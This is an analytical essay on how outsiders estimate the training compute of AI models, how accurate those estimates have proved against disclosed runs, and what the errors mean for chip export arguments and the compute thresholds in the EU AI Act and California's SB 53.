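Errors don't cancel when the compute threshold is fixed. Kumar and Manning also studied a threshold that moves with the largest run to date. Errors matter a little less there, because a mistake such as using the wrong number format would affect the estimates for both that run and the run being compared with it.

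### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI's database of AI models labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones, so the top of a "speculative" interval is about a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI has defined the labels as 90% intervals since June 2024. The training compute in the worked example has an error of a factor of 3.5, which is slightly too large for "confident", so it would be labeled "likely".

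The label depends on what the estimator had to assume. An estimate is "confident" if the developer reported the compute or if only the utilization is missing. It is "likely" if more information is missing, and "speculative" if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges, as the one for GPT-4 does. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half that of Llama 3.1 405B. Taken literally, the "speculative" label allows anything from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 63% chance that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 FLOP and a 22% chance that it exceeded 10^26.

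This is good practice because readers can use each label's numerical meaning in their own calculations. The system is coarse, however, because an entry has only one label for its compute, parameters and training data. The least certain of the three sets the label, so the compute may be better known than the label suggests. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an introduction for users, describes the entries as "accurate within" these factors. The 90% figure is in the documentation instead, so a reader could easily miss that about one value in ten should fall outside the stated range.

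### What an estimate should state

To be usable in a policy document, an estimate should state at least:

- the quantity, its date, the number format behind the chip speeds, and whether post-training is included;
- a central value, a range, and the probability that the range is meant to cover;
- the value, range and source of each input, with guesses marked as guesses;
- which errors the calculation treats as independent, which inputs come from other estimates, and any known bias;
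- the circumstances in which the range applies;
- the probability that the true value is on the other side of any threshold that matters to the argument.

Published work already meets many of these requirements. Epoch AI published every intermediate quantity behind its estimates of developers' computing power. Kumar and Manning forecast that, if current trends continue, there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. A similar forecast by Epoch AI gives separate "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios, each with an 80% range for the uncertainties they share. This separates uncertainty about the industry's future from uncertainty about the inputs.

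For the developer in the worked example, a short statement could be enough: "We estimate that the largest training run will take 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, with a 90% range of 8 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^26. There is about a one in ten chance that it stays below 10^26. We assume a million H100-equivalents, rated at their 16-bit speed, of which 9% train the model for 90 days at 40% utilization. Most of the error comes from the 9%, which is a guess based on two earlier runs by another company. We treat the errors as independent and assume that the developer keeps serving customers during the run."

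## Checking published estimates against realized runs

Published estimates and their ranges can be checked only against realized runs whose chips, hours or compute the developer has disclosed. There are few such runs for leading models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Nineteen came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI put none of those 19 in its most precise class and gave no figure for eight of them. Its most precise estimates were mostly for models from Meta, Nvidia and Chinese companies.

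Many apparent checks therefore only compare one outsider's estimate with another's. Such a comparison can reveal a mistake but not which estimate contains it, and two estimates may agree because both rely on the same rumor.

### Compute inferred from test scores

When a developer discloses neither its chips nor the size of its model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads an estimate for the undisclosed model off each curve and takes the median. Newer models score higher with the same compute, so it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It leaves out reasoning models such as o1 because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

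To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and estimated the removed models' compute from their scores. It removed some models one at a time and, in another version, all the Llama 3 models at once.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 too high |
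| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 too high |

Across all the models tested, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The curves were fitted without the models they had to predict, so this is a real test of prediction. The result is good for a method that uses no information about chips or training time.

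The worst miss in the table, for DeepSeek-V2, is probably due to the model's efficiency. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, designed to need little computation for its size. An efficient model can get the same scores as one with a bigger training run, so the curves overestimated the compute used to train DeepSeek-V2.

The method is also less precise near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens. On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. If the curve is a standard logistic, going from 50% to 55% takes 1.8 times as much compute, and going from 85% to 90% takes 3.8 times as much. So a few lucky guesses can considerably shift the estimate for a strong model.

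Compute estimates based on benchmark scores become too high as the curves used to make them age. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, curves fitted to models six months older than the one being estimated give a figure 2.4 times too high. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

All the models in the table come from developers who release them for download, but the method is mainly useful for developers who don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can't be downloaded, allows a rough check. Epoch AI inferred from the model's scores that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that much compute costs about $50 million, which is consistent with the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

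### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, classed it as a 10^26 FLOP model. According to his later correction, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic contacted him to say that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger.

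At the same price and utilization as before, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the run took 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the original figure was three to seven times too high. But the price and utilization are guesses, and training with 8-bit numbers could have provided up to twice as much computation for the same money. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 to allow for this kind of uncertainty.

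This is a real test of the estimate, though Anthropic gave only an upper limit on compute and a vague cost. The estimate probably went wrong by treating the model's quality as a sign of its compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the best models of its time, and xAI's Grok 3, released the same month, probably did take more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic's remark about future models could also mislead a forecaster. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, at most three times Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

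### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, gave the most detail about these models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said some of them, including models that advanced the frontier, had taken much less than 10^26 FLOP. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing them.

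The disclosure can be compared with estimates by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Nesov's method is the chip formula with fixed assumptions: a company trains its largest model for three months, with 8-bit numbers, at 40% utilization. Nesov (2026), in *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*, applied it to each year's largest models:

| Year of the model | Assumed chips or power | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
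|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or equivalent | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 |

For Claude Opus 4 and its successors up to Opus 4.8, Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN after the disclosure, Nesov changed nearly every part of that guess:

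| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s for three months | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Resulting compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Both routes to training compute give the last figure. With the chip formula, 25,000 H100s perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The other route gives

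6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate fell by a factor of four. Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, and halving the number of chips accounts for the rest.

Nesov had also checked the old guess against Anthropic's prices and reported profit margins and found them consistent. The new guess was a smaller model, which costs less to run, so it implied margins that were too high. Nesov lowered them by assuming that the chips serving users run at about 40% utilization instead of 60–70%. The original check was therefore weaker than it looked, because overestimates of model size and utilization can offset each other and still give the right margin.

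The disclosure tests only the earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If any Opus 4 model released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, that guess was at least three times too high for that model. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did, but the disclosure doesn't cover Opus 4.5, which came out in 2025. The new figure remains untested because Nesov chose it to fit the disclosure.

The forecast of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 was for the year's largest models, so the disclosure doesn't show that it was at least 13 times too high. Nesov had in mind Claude Mythos 5, which could be an exception, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. After the disclosure, Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the related Claude Fable 5.0. For Anthropic's next very large run, planned for January 2027, the forecast fell from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. All three estimates fell by about a factor of four. Such similar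 reductions are reasonable if the same assumptions were wrong each time, but Anthropic has disclosed nothing that would confirm them for the largest models.

### The limits of Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can't calculate the error in any published estimate without compute totals for individual models. Anthropic also sells small models, which makes a claim about "most" of its models more likely to be true. The models that advanced the frontier are better evidence, but Anthropic said only that some of them were below 10^26 FLOP.

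The disclosure also doesn't test Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A true value somewhat below 10^26 would still fall in that range. If later Opus models share Opus 4's pretraining, as Nesov has guessed, the disclosure is indirect evidence that the central estimate is too high. But that depends on whether Anthropic counts the original pretraining in the compute of a model built on an older model.

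The disclosure makes it riskier to infer the size of a run from a company's budget. By You's count, compute and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at $140 million, would be about 1.4% of that.

It conflicts less with the rule that a company's largest run uses about 9% of its chips for 90 days, give or take a factor of 4 to 5. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range of about 7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27. If Anthropic's largest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would be almost exactly right. If it took less than 10^26 FLOP, the true share of chips would be under 3%, close to the bottom of the rule's range.

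### DeepSeek-V3 and the 50,000 chips

DeepSeek has published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for the two routes to check each other. The model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.66 million H800-hours. An outsider who knew only that figure and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 15% too high. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B is 16% too high. The method works well for runs like these once the chip-hours are known. The small remaining error arises because utilization was about 35% in both runs, below the assumed 40%.

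In January 2025, some commentators argued that a company with as much hardware as DeepSeek was thought to have could not have trained a leading model for $5.6 million. DeepSeek had arrived at about that total by valuing the chip-hours for the whole run, including post-training, at $2 each. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each.

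Both claims can be true because they measure different things. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, about 4% of 50,000, for 54 days. The other chips could serve users, run experiments, train other models or work for the hedge fund. The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run, and DeepSeek said in its technical report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Owning all the chips costs much more, and so does developing the model from the beginning.

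Someone who assumed that all 50,000 chips had worked on DeepSeek-V3 for those 54 days, at the same utilization and speed, would have estimated about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 24 times the actual figure. As with GPT-5, the error comes from assuming the wrong number of chips were used for the run, not from miscounting the total.

The case is also a modest test of the 9% rule, which is based on two OpenAI runs. DeepSeek-V3's run was equivalent to about 1,230 chips for 90 days, or 2.5% of 50,000, which is barely within the range of 2% to 40%. But the 50,000 chips probably included many H20s, which are much slower at arithmetic. If 30,000 were H20s, the total would be about 24,500 H100-equivalents, and the run's share would be 5%. Both percentages are uncertain because DeepSeek has not confirmed the 50,000 figure.

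### Four estimates for GPT-4.5

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and outside estimates of it differ by a factor of nine:

| Basis | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 |
| About 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 6 × 10^26 |

The lowest figure is from Epoch AI's list of large models. The second row is calculated from the ranges for chips and training time in Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending, assuming 40% utilization at 16-bit speed. The third is from Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, which gives the same estimate for Grok 3. The last is Nesov's later figure for the largest models of 2025, probably including GPT-4.5. Nesov's two estimates differ only because of the number format.

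The conflict between the first two rows is hard to explain as ordinary error. The low end of the second range combines the lowest chip count with the shortest training time. If the errors in the two are independent, the range narrows to about 1.5 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, not counting the error in utilization. The figure from benchmark scores is less than half the low end of this narrower range. Matching it would require utilization of about 10% with the middle values for chips and time, or 21% with the lowest values. OpenAI's engineers have described a very slow start to the run, so its average utilization may well have been under 40%. But they also sped the run up considerably as it went on, which makes 10% unlikely.

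The chip-based estimate is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI used the chips and training time directly in its analysis of OpenAI's spending because, it said, it had better evidence about them than about the total in FLOP. The score-based method would underestimate GPT-4.5's training compute if the model got less out of that compute than the models behind the curves did, just as it overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, which got more.

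What GPT-5 shows about scaling depends on which estimate is used. GPT-5 took about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4.5 under the middle chip-based estimate, but about four-fifths as much under the score-based one, in which case OpenAI would have reduced its training compute only slightly.

Estimates for GPT-4o also conflict. Epoch AI inferred 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's scores and assumed 1 to 5 × 10^25 in its spending analysis. Nesov thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o with the compute available in late 2023 and early 2024, which is 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the table of yearly forecasts. That is about five times the estimate from scores, and the number format again explains a factor of two of the gap. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 provides a true test, so these conflicts show only that at least one estimate for each model is badly wrong.

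### GPT-4 and Grok 3

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nesov estimates about 2 × 10^25, based on roughly 24,000 A100s. These figures are close, but both rely on secondhand reports, and if those are wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same amount.

Inflection, another AI developer, has provided a weak check on the estimate for GPT-4. It reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2, and later said that Inflection-2.5, a better model, had taken 40% as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 took 8.4 × 10^24, less than the older model. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10^25. It could equally have raised its estimate for GPT-4 to 2.5 × 10^25. The discrepancy is only about 20%, but Inflection may have known no more about GPT-4 than other outsiders did.

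Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.5 times Nesov's tentative estimate of 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI based its figure on training time, hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk, and put it in its most precise class of estimates.

A later estimate for Grok 4 raises a doubt about this. Epoch AI scaled up from Grok 3 to estimate that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, those hours amount to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok 3, the smaller run. The two estimates are consistent only if utilization was above 52%, or if xAI did much of the training in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Its estimates of Grok 4's training cost ($490 million) and electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) don't provide independent support, because it derived both from the same 246 million hours.

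### Chip-hours without a token count

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download in August 2025 and reports in the model's documentation, *gpt-oss*, that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 6.0 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers.

The other method uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. But OpenAI gives the amount of text only as "trillions of tokens". To use 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a model with so few active parameters would have to process 98 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B did. If the training used 8-bit numbers, the figure would be 196 trillion.

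OpenAI may have used that much text, or its chips may have run far below 40% utilization. If it used 15 trillion tokens, the run took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and utilization was 6% of the 16-bit peak. Low utilization is plausible because the model processes each token with only 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, which makes it hard to keep the chips busy. Some of the hours may have gone into reinforcement learning.

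The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters, about 70% as many as the larger model, but its training took just over a tenth of the chip-hours. The larger model therefore took about seven times as many chip-hours as the difference in active parameters would explain. OpenAI must have trained the larger model on much more text, used the chips much less efficiently, or both.

Estimates of gpt-oss-120b's compute from chip-hours alone thus range from about 5 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 13. For DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, estimates from the same information were off by about 15%. Chip-hours are enough only if utilization was typical, and utilization may not be typical for mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters.

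### The cases side by side

The last column of this table shows whether each row tests an estimate against the developer's own figures or only compares two estimates.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) and date | Method | Later disclosure or second estimate | Factor of error | Step that failed | True test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 × 10^24, by 2025 | Benchmark scores | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 too high | Efficiency mistaken for compute | Yes |
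| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.8 × 10^24, after release | Disclosed chip-hours, 40% utilization | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.15 too high | Utilization | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 × 10^25, implied by the chip claim of January 2025 | All 50,000 chips for 54 days | 3.3 × 10^24 on 2,048 chips | 24 too high | Assigning chips to the run | Yes, but of an assumption |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10^26, early 2025 | Grouping with other leading models | Below 10^26; tens of millions of dollars | Probably 3 to 7 too high | Quality taken as a sign of compute | Yes, with a vague answer |
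| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | 3 × 10^26, 2026 | Chips and prices | Most 2026 models below 10^26 | At least 3 too high for any model below the limit | Probably number format and number of chips | Partly |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10^27, 2026 | Share of the company's chips | None | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, 2025 | Comparison with other models | None | Unknown | Unknown | No |
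| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 from chips and time | 2 to 9 too low, if the second estimate is right | Probably the step from scores to compute | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25, by 2025 | Reported chips and time | About 2 × 10^25 from similar reports | About 1 | None visible | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26, 2025 | Chips, time and public statements | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Unclear | No |
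| gpt-oss-120b | 3 to 6 × 10^24, after release | Disclosed chip-hours, 40% utilization | Token count not published | Possibly 7 to 13 too high | Possibly utilization | No |

### Do the errors lean one way?

In the true tests, the estimates are mostly too high. Epoch AI's method overestimated five of the seven results it listed and underestimated the other two. Across all seven, its estimates were too high by a factor of 1.4 on average. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also too high, and those for the later Opus models probably were too. McCandlish says that estimates for Claude are generally too high.

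There are good reasons to expect outsiders' estimates of training compute to be too high. Outsiders can see a company's chips and spending grow, but not how much of them goes into experiments rather than the final training run. They tend to assume that a better model took more compute, when the developer may have found better methods. Using 8-bit speeds for a run that used 16-bit numbers doubles the estimate. An outsider can easily make all of these mistakes at once.

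But developers also choose what to correct. Anthropic contacted Mollick about a figure that was too high. A company has less reason to object when outsiders underestimate its compute, because a low figure makes it look efficient and keeps its model below legal thresholds. Public corrections would therefore mostly involve overestimates even if underestimates were equally common. Epoch AI's test avoids this problem because the developers had published the actual figures regardless of what outsiders thought, and its errors lean only slightly in one direction. Seven results, including three for related Llama models, are also too few to establish a bias.

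Estimates can also be too low. The score-based figure for GPT-4.5 probably is, and the US government's estimated upper limit on Huawei's 2025 chip output seems to have been too low by a factor of four. Dividing every estimate by the same number would therefore make some of them less accurate.

The correction should depend on the estimation method. When the chip-hours are known and the model is ordinary, assuming 35% utilization instead of 40% removes most of the error. Estimates from benchmark scores should be lowered, by more the older the curves are, unless there is evidence that the developer used its compute poorly. Estimates based on a company's total chips should start from the small shares that real runs have used. For Anthropic, the disclosure justifies a lower central estimate for ordinary releases, but less clearly for its largest models.

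### Are the disclosed runs typical?

The best-documented training runs are probably not typical of those for leading models. Meta and DeepSeek published details of successful runs, and both used their chips efficiently. Failed runs and runs with poor utilization rarely appear in technical reports. If they did, the chip formula's error would probably be larger than 15%.

In Epoch AI's list, every estimate based on parameter and token counts, or on a compute total the developer reported, is for a model from outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these models took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Nobody has tested the methods on a disclosed run of several times 10^26 FLOP, although policy arguments are often about runs of that size or larger.

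McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, though it can't see their figures. If so, an estimate that is four times too high for Claude might be about right for a competitor's model with similar scores. Anthropic also has a stake in these figures, because it has argued since June 2026 for regulating large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP, and low compute figures for capable models support that argument. That is no reason to doubt the disclosure, especially since McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

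There have been too few true tests so far to tell whether published 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Most of the estimates that failed came without a range, and Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was based on the disclosure itself. Even ten independent tests would not be enough, because ranges that contained the truth only 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of missing at most once.

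## Testing three policy arguments against the error

An estimate of a well-known developer's effective compute can easily be wrong by a factor of 5, and an estimate for a whole country by a factor of 20. Some policy arguments can still hold despite errors of that size. Whether an argument does depends on how many steps of the calculation its conclusion requires and which errors cancel out in those steps.

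### The case against selling H200s to China

The Council on Foreign Relations made one of the clearest quantitative arguments against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. It estimated that a million H200s would raise the compute China installs in 2026 by 250% and let China's AI industry close the gap with the United States. The 250% figure requires only a count of chips, but the conclusion about the gap also depends on how many extra chips it takes to catch up with a better model, which is much harder to estimate.

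Even the 250% figure is doubtful. If a million H200s add that much, China would otherwise install only about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, but Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000. Measured against Huawei's output, the H200s would add about 114%, which is still a large increase but would roughly double China's new compute instead of more than tripling it.

The American lead in compute remains large after this correction. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of that goes to the United States, matching its share of the world's AI computing power since 2022, American buyers get about 19 times as much new compute as Huawei makes. If China also bought the 890,000 H200s that the rule allowed, the ratio would fall to about 9. Counting Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise both ratios. The Institute for Progress, which used different inputs,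 put the ratio without exports between 21 and 49.

A ninefold lead would have to be wrong by a factor of nine to change the ranking. If each chip count is right to within a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the ratio is right to within a factor of 1.8. So the claim about the ratio holds except in the scenario with the largest sales, unrestricted exports. Near the bottom of the institute's range for that scenario, the American lead falls to 1.2, and an error of 1.8 times could put China ahead.

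### From a lead in chips to a lead in months

How long a lead in compute lasts depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If one side has R times as much compute as the other, and the requirement falls by a factor of G each year, the side with less compute reaches the same capability later by

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln G

With 72% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, R is 7.2. The formula then gives these lags:

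| Yearly fall in required compute (G) | Lag with a 7.2-fold difference |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 8.5 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

At the start of 2026, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was about 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or seven to eight months at the recent rate of progress. The formula comes closest to this lag with the 16-fold and 60-fold rates, which MIRI measured for followers. Those rates make sense here because Chinese developers can learn from American models. But a single observation can't confirm a formula when the analyst chooses the rate after seeing the lag. Someone who had used the threefold rate in advance would have predicted a lag about three times too long.

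The real lag may also be longer if Chinese developers tune their models more to benchmarks. Companies rather than countries train models, and nobody has published a reliable ratio for Alibaba and Google.

The share of the lag that additional chips would remove, however, does not depend on the rate. It is the logarithm of the factor by which China's compute grows, divided by the logarithm of R. If all of China's compute rose 3.5-fold (a 250% increase), the lag would shrink by 63%, or almost five months.

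But the 250% applies only to chips installed in 2026, and Chinese developers keep using their older ones. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory at the end of 2025. Huawei's expected output would bring that to about 2.7 million a year later, and adding a million H200s would raise the total by 37%, to 3.7 million. If the H200s were spread evenly over the country, they would remove about a sixth of the lag, or a little over a month. The effect would be even smaller if the total should include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

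The chips might do much more if one company had them all. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much hardware as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. DeepSeek may have had about 24,500 H100-equivalents in early 2025, so the purchase would multiply its compute by twelve. At 9 index points for every tenfold increase, that would add about 10 points, slightly more than the gap between Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro.

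This is the best case for the council's conclusion, and it depends on several uncertain numbers. DeepSeek has never confirmed its chip count. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute ranged from less than 4 to 19 points across the Llama models that Epoch AI used to derive its average. DeepSeek would also have to use its new chips as effectively as its old ones, which is not guaranteed. Meta, for example, has had weak results despite having many chips.

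Events in 2026 did not test the forecast. Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the rule allowed. The observed gap is therefore some evidence of how compute converts into months, but very little evidence of what large exports would have done.

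### Experiments and deployment

Defenders of export controls can reply that the lag between the best models is the wrong thing to measure. Developers use most of their chips for experiments and serving users. A Chinese developer with few chips might still match an American model within months, but it would have tried fewer ideas and could serve fewer customers. Where AI agents do research or look for security flaws, both the number that can run at once and how good each one is matter.

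They can also point out that seven or eight months can mean a large difference in capability. When Epoch AI introduced the index, a difference of 9 points corresponded to tasks about three times as long.

The reply about deployment is stronger than the original argument because it doesn't require estimating a scaling law or a rate of algorithmic progress. The work a country's chips can do grows roughly in proportion to their number. The main source of error is the unit used to count the chips. If an H20 runs finished models as well as an H100 does, counting in H100-equivalents understates its value for deployment by a factor of nearly seven.

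Some evidence also supports critics of the controls. A sevenfold difference in compute coincided with a capability lag of well under a year, and distillation will probably keep such lags short. DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. More than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from chips they use remotely in other countries, which a ban on sales to China doesn't cover.

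Most of these points count against the claim that controls keep China's models far behind. They count much less against the claim about deployment, because copying a method doesn't supply the chips to run the resulting model. Remote access is the exception, because it provides chips for both developing and running models.

### Two legal thresholds and a factor of 3

Laws on AI models avoid part of this difficulty by setting thresholds in training compute rather than capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack.

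California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill before it passed, excluding models below that threshold and raising the annual revenue that makes a company a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million.

Outsiders often can't tell which models these laws cover. The table shows how a threefold error in either direction would affect some published estimates.

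| Model | Central estimate (FLOP) | If the estimate is 3 times too high | If it is 3 times too low | Threshold it could cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 | Neither, but only just |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
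| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5, from chips and time | 2.6 × 10^26 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | Neither |

An error of this size can move any model between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP across the European threshold, and any model between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 across the Californian one. Hardly any of the space between DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 is safe from both. (For DeepSeek-V3 itself the error is hypothetical, since its developer published enough to calculate the figure.)

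The error matters less for the laws than it seems to, because they rely on developers' own calculations. The European Commission expects these to be accurate to within 30%, so only models between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be put on the wrong side of the European threshold.

The larger error applies again when an outsider has to check a developer's report. An inspector who knew only how many chips a company owned could easily miss a reported figure that was three times too low. Heim and Koessler argue that companies such as cloud providers could verify a customer's compute without learning how the customer trains its models. These companies would know the chip-hours, which give a good estimate of compute for models like DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B but leave a wide range for gpt-oss-120b.

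### How many models the thresholds cover

In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and only two were above 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. Their 90% forecast ranges for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one. They also expected the number of newly covered models to grow each year.

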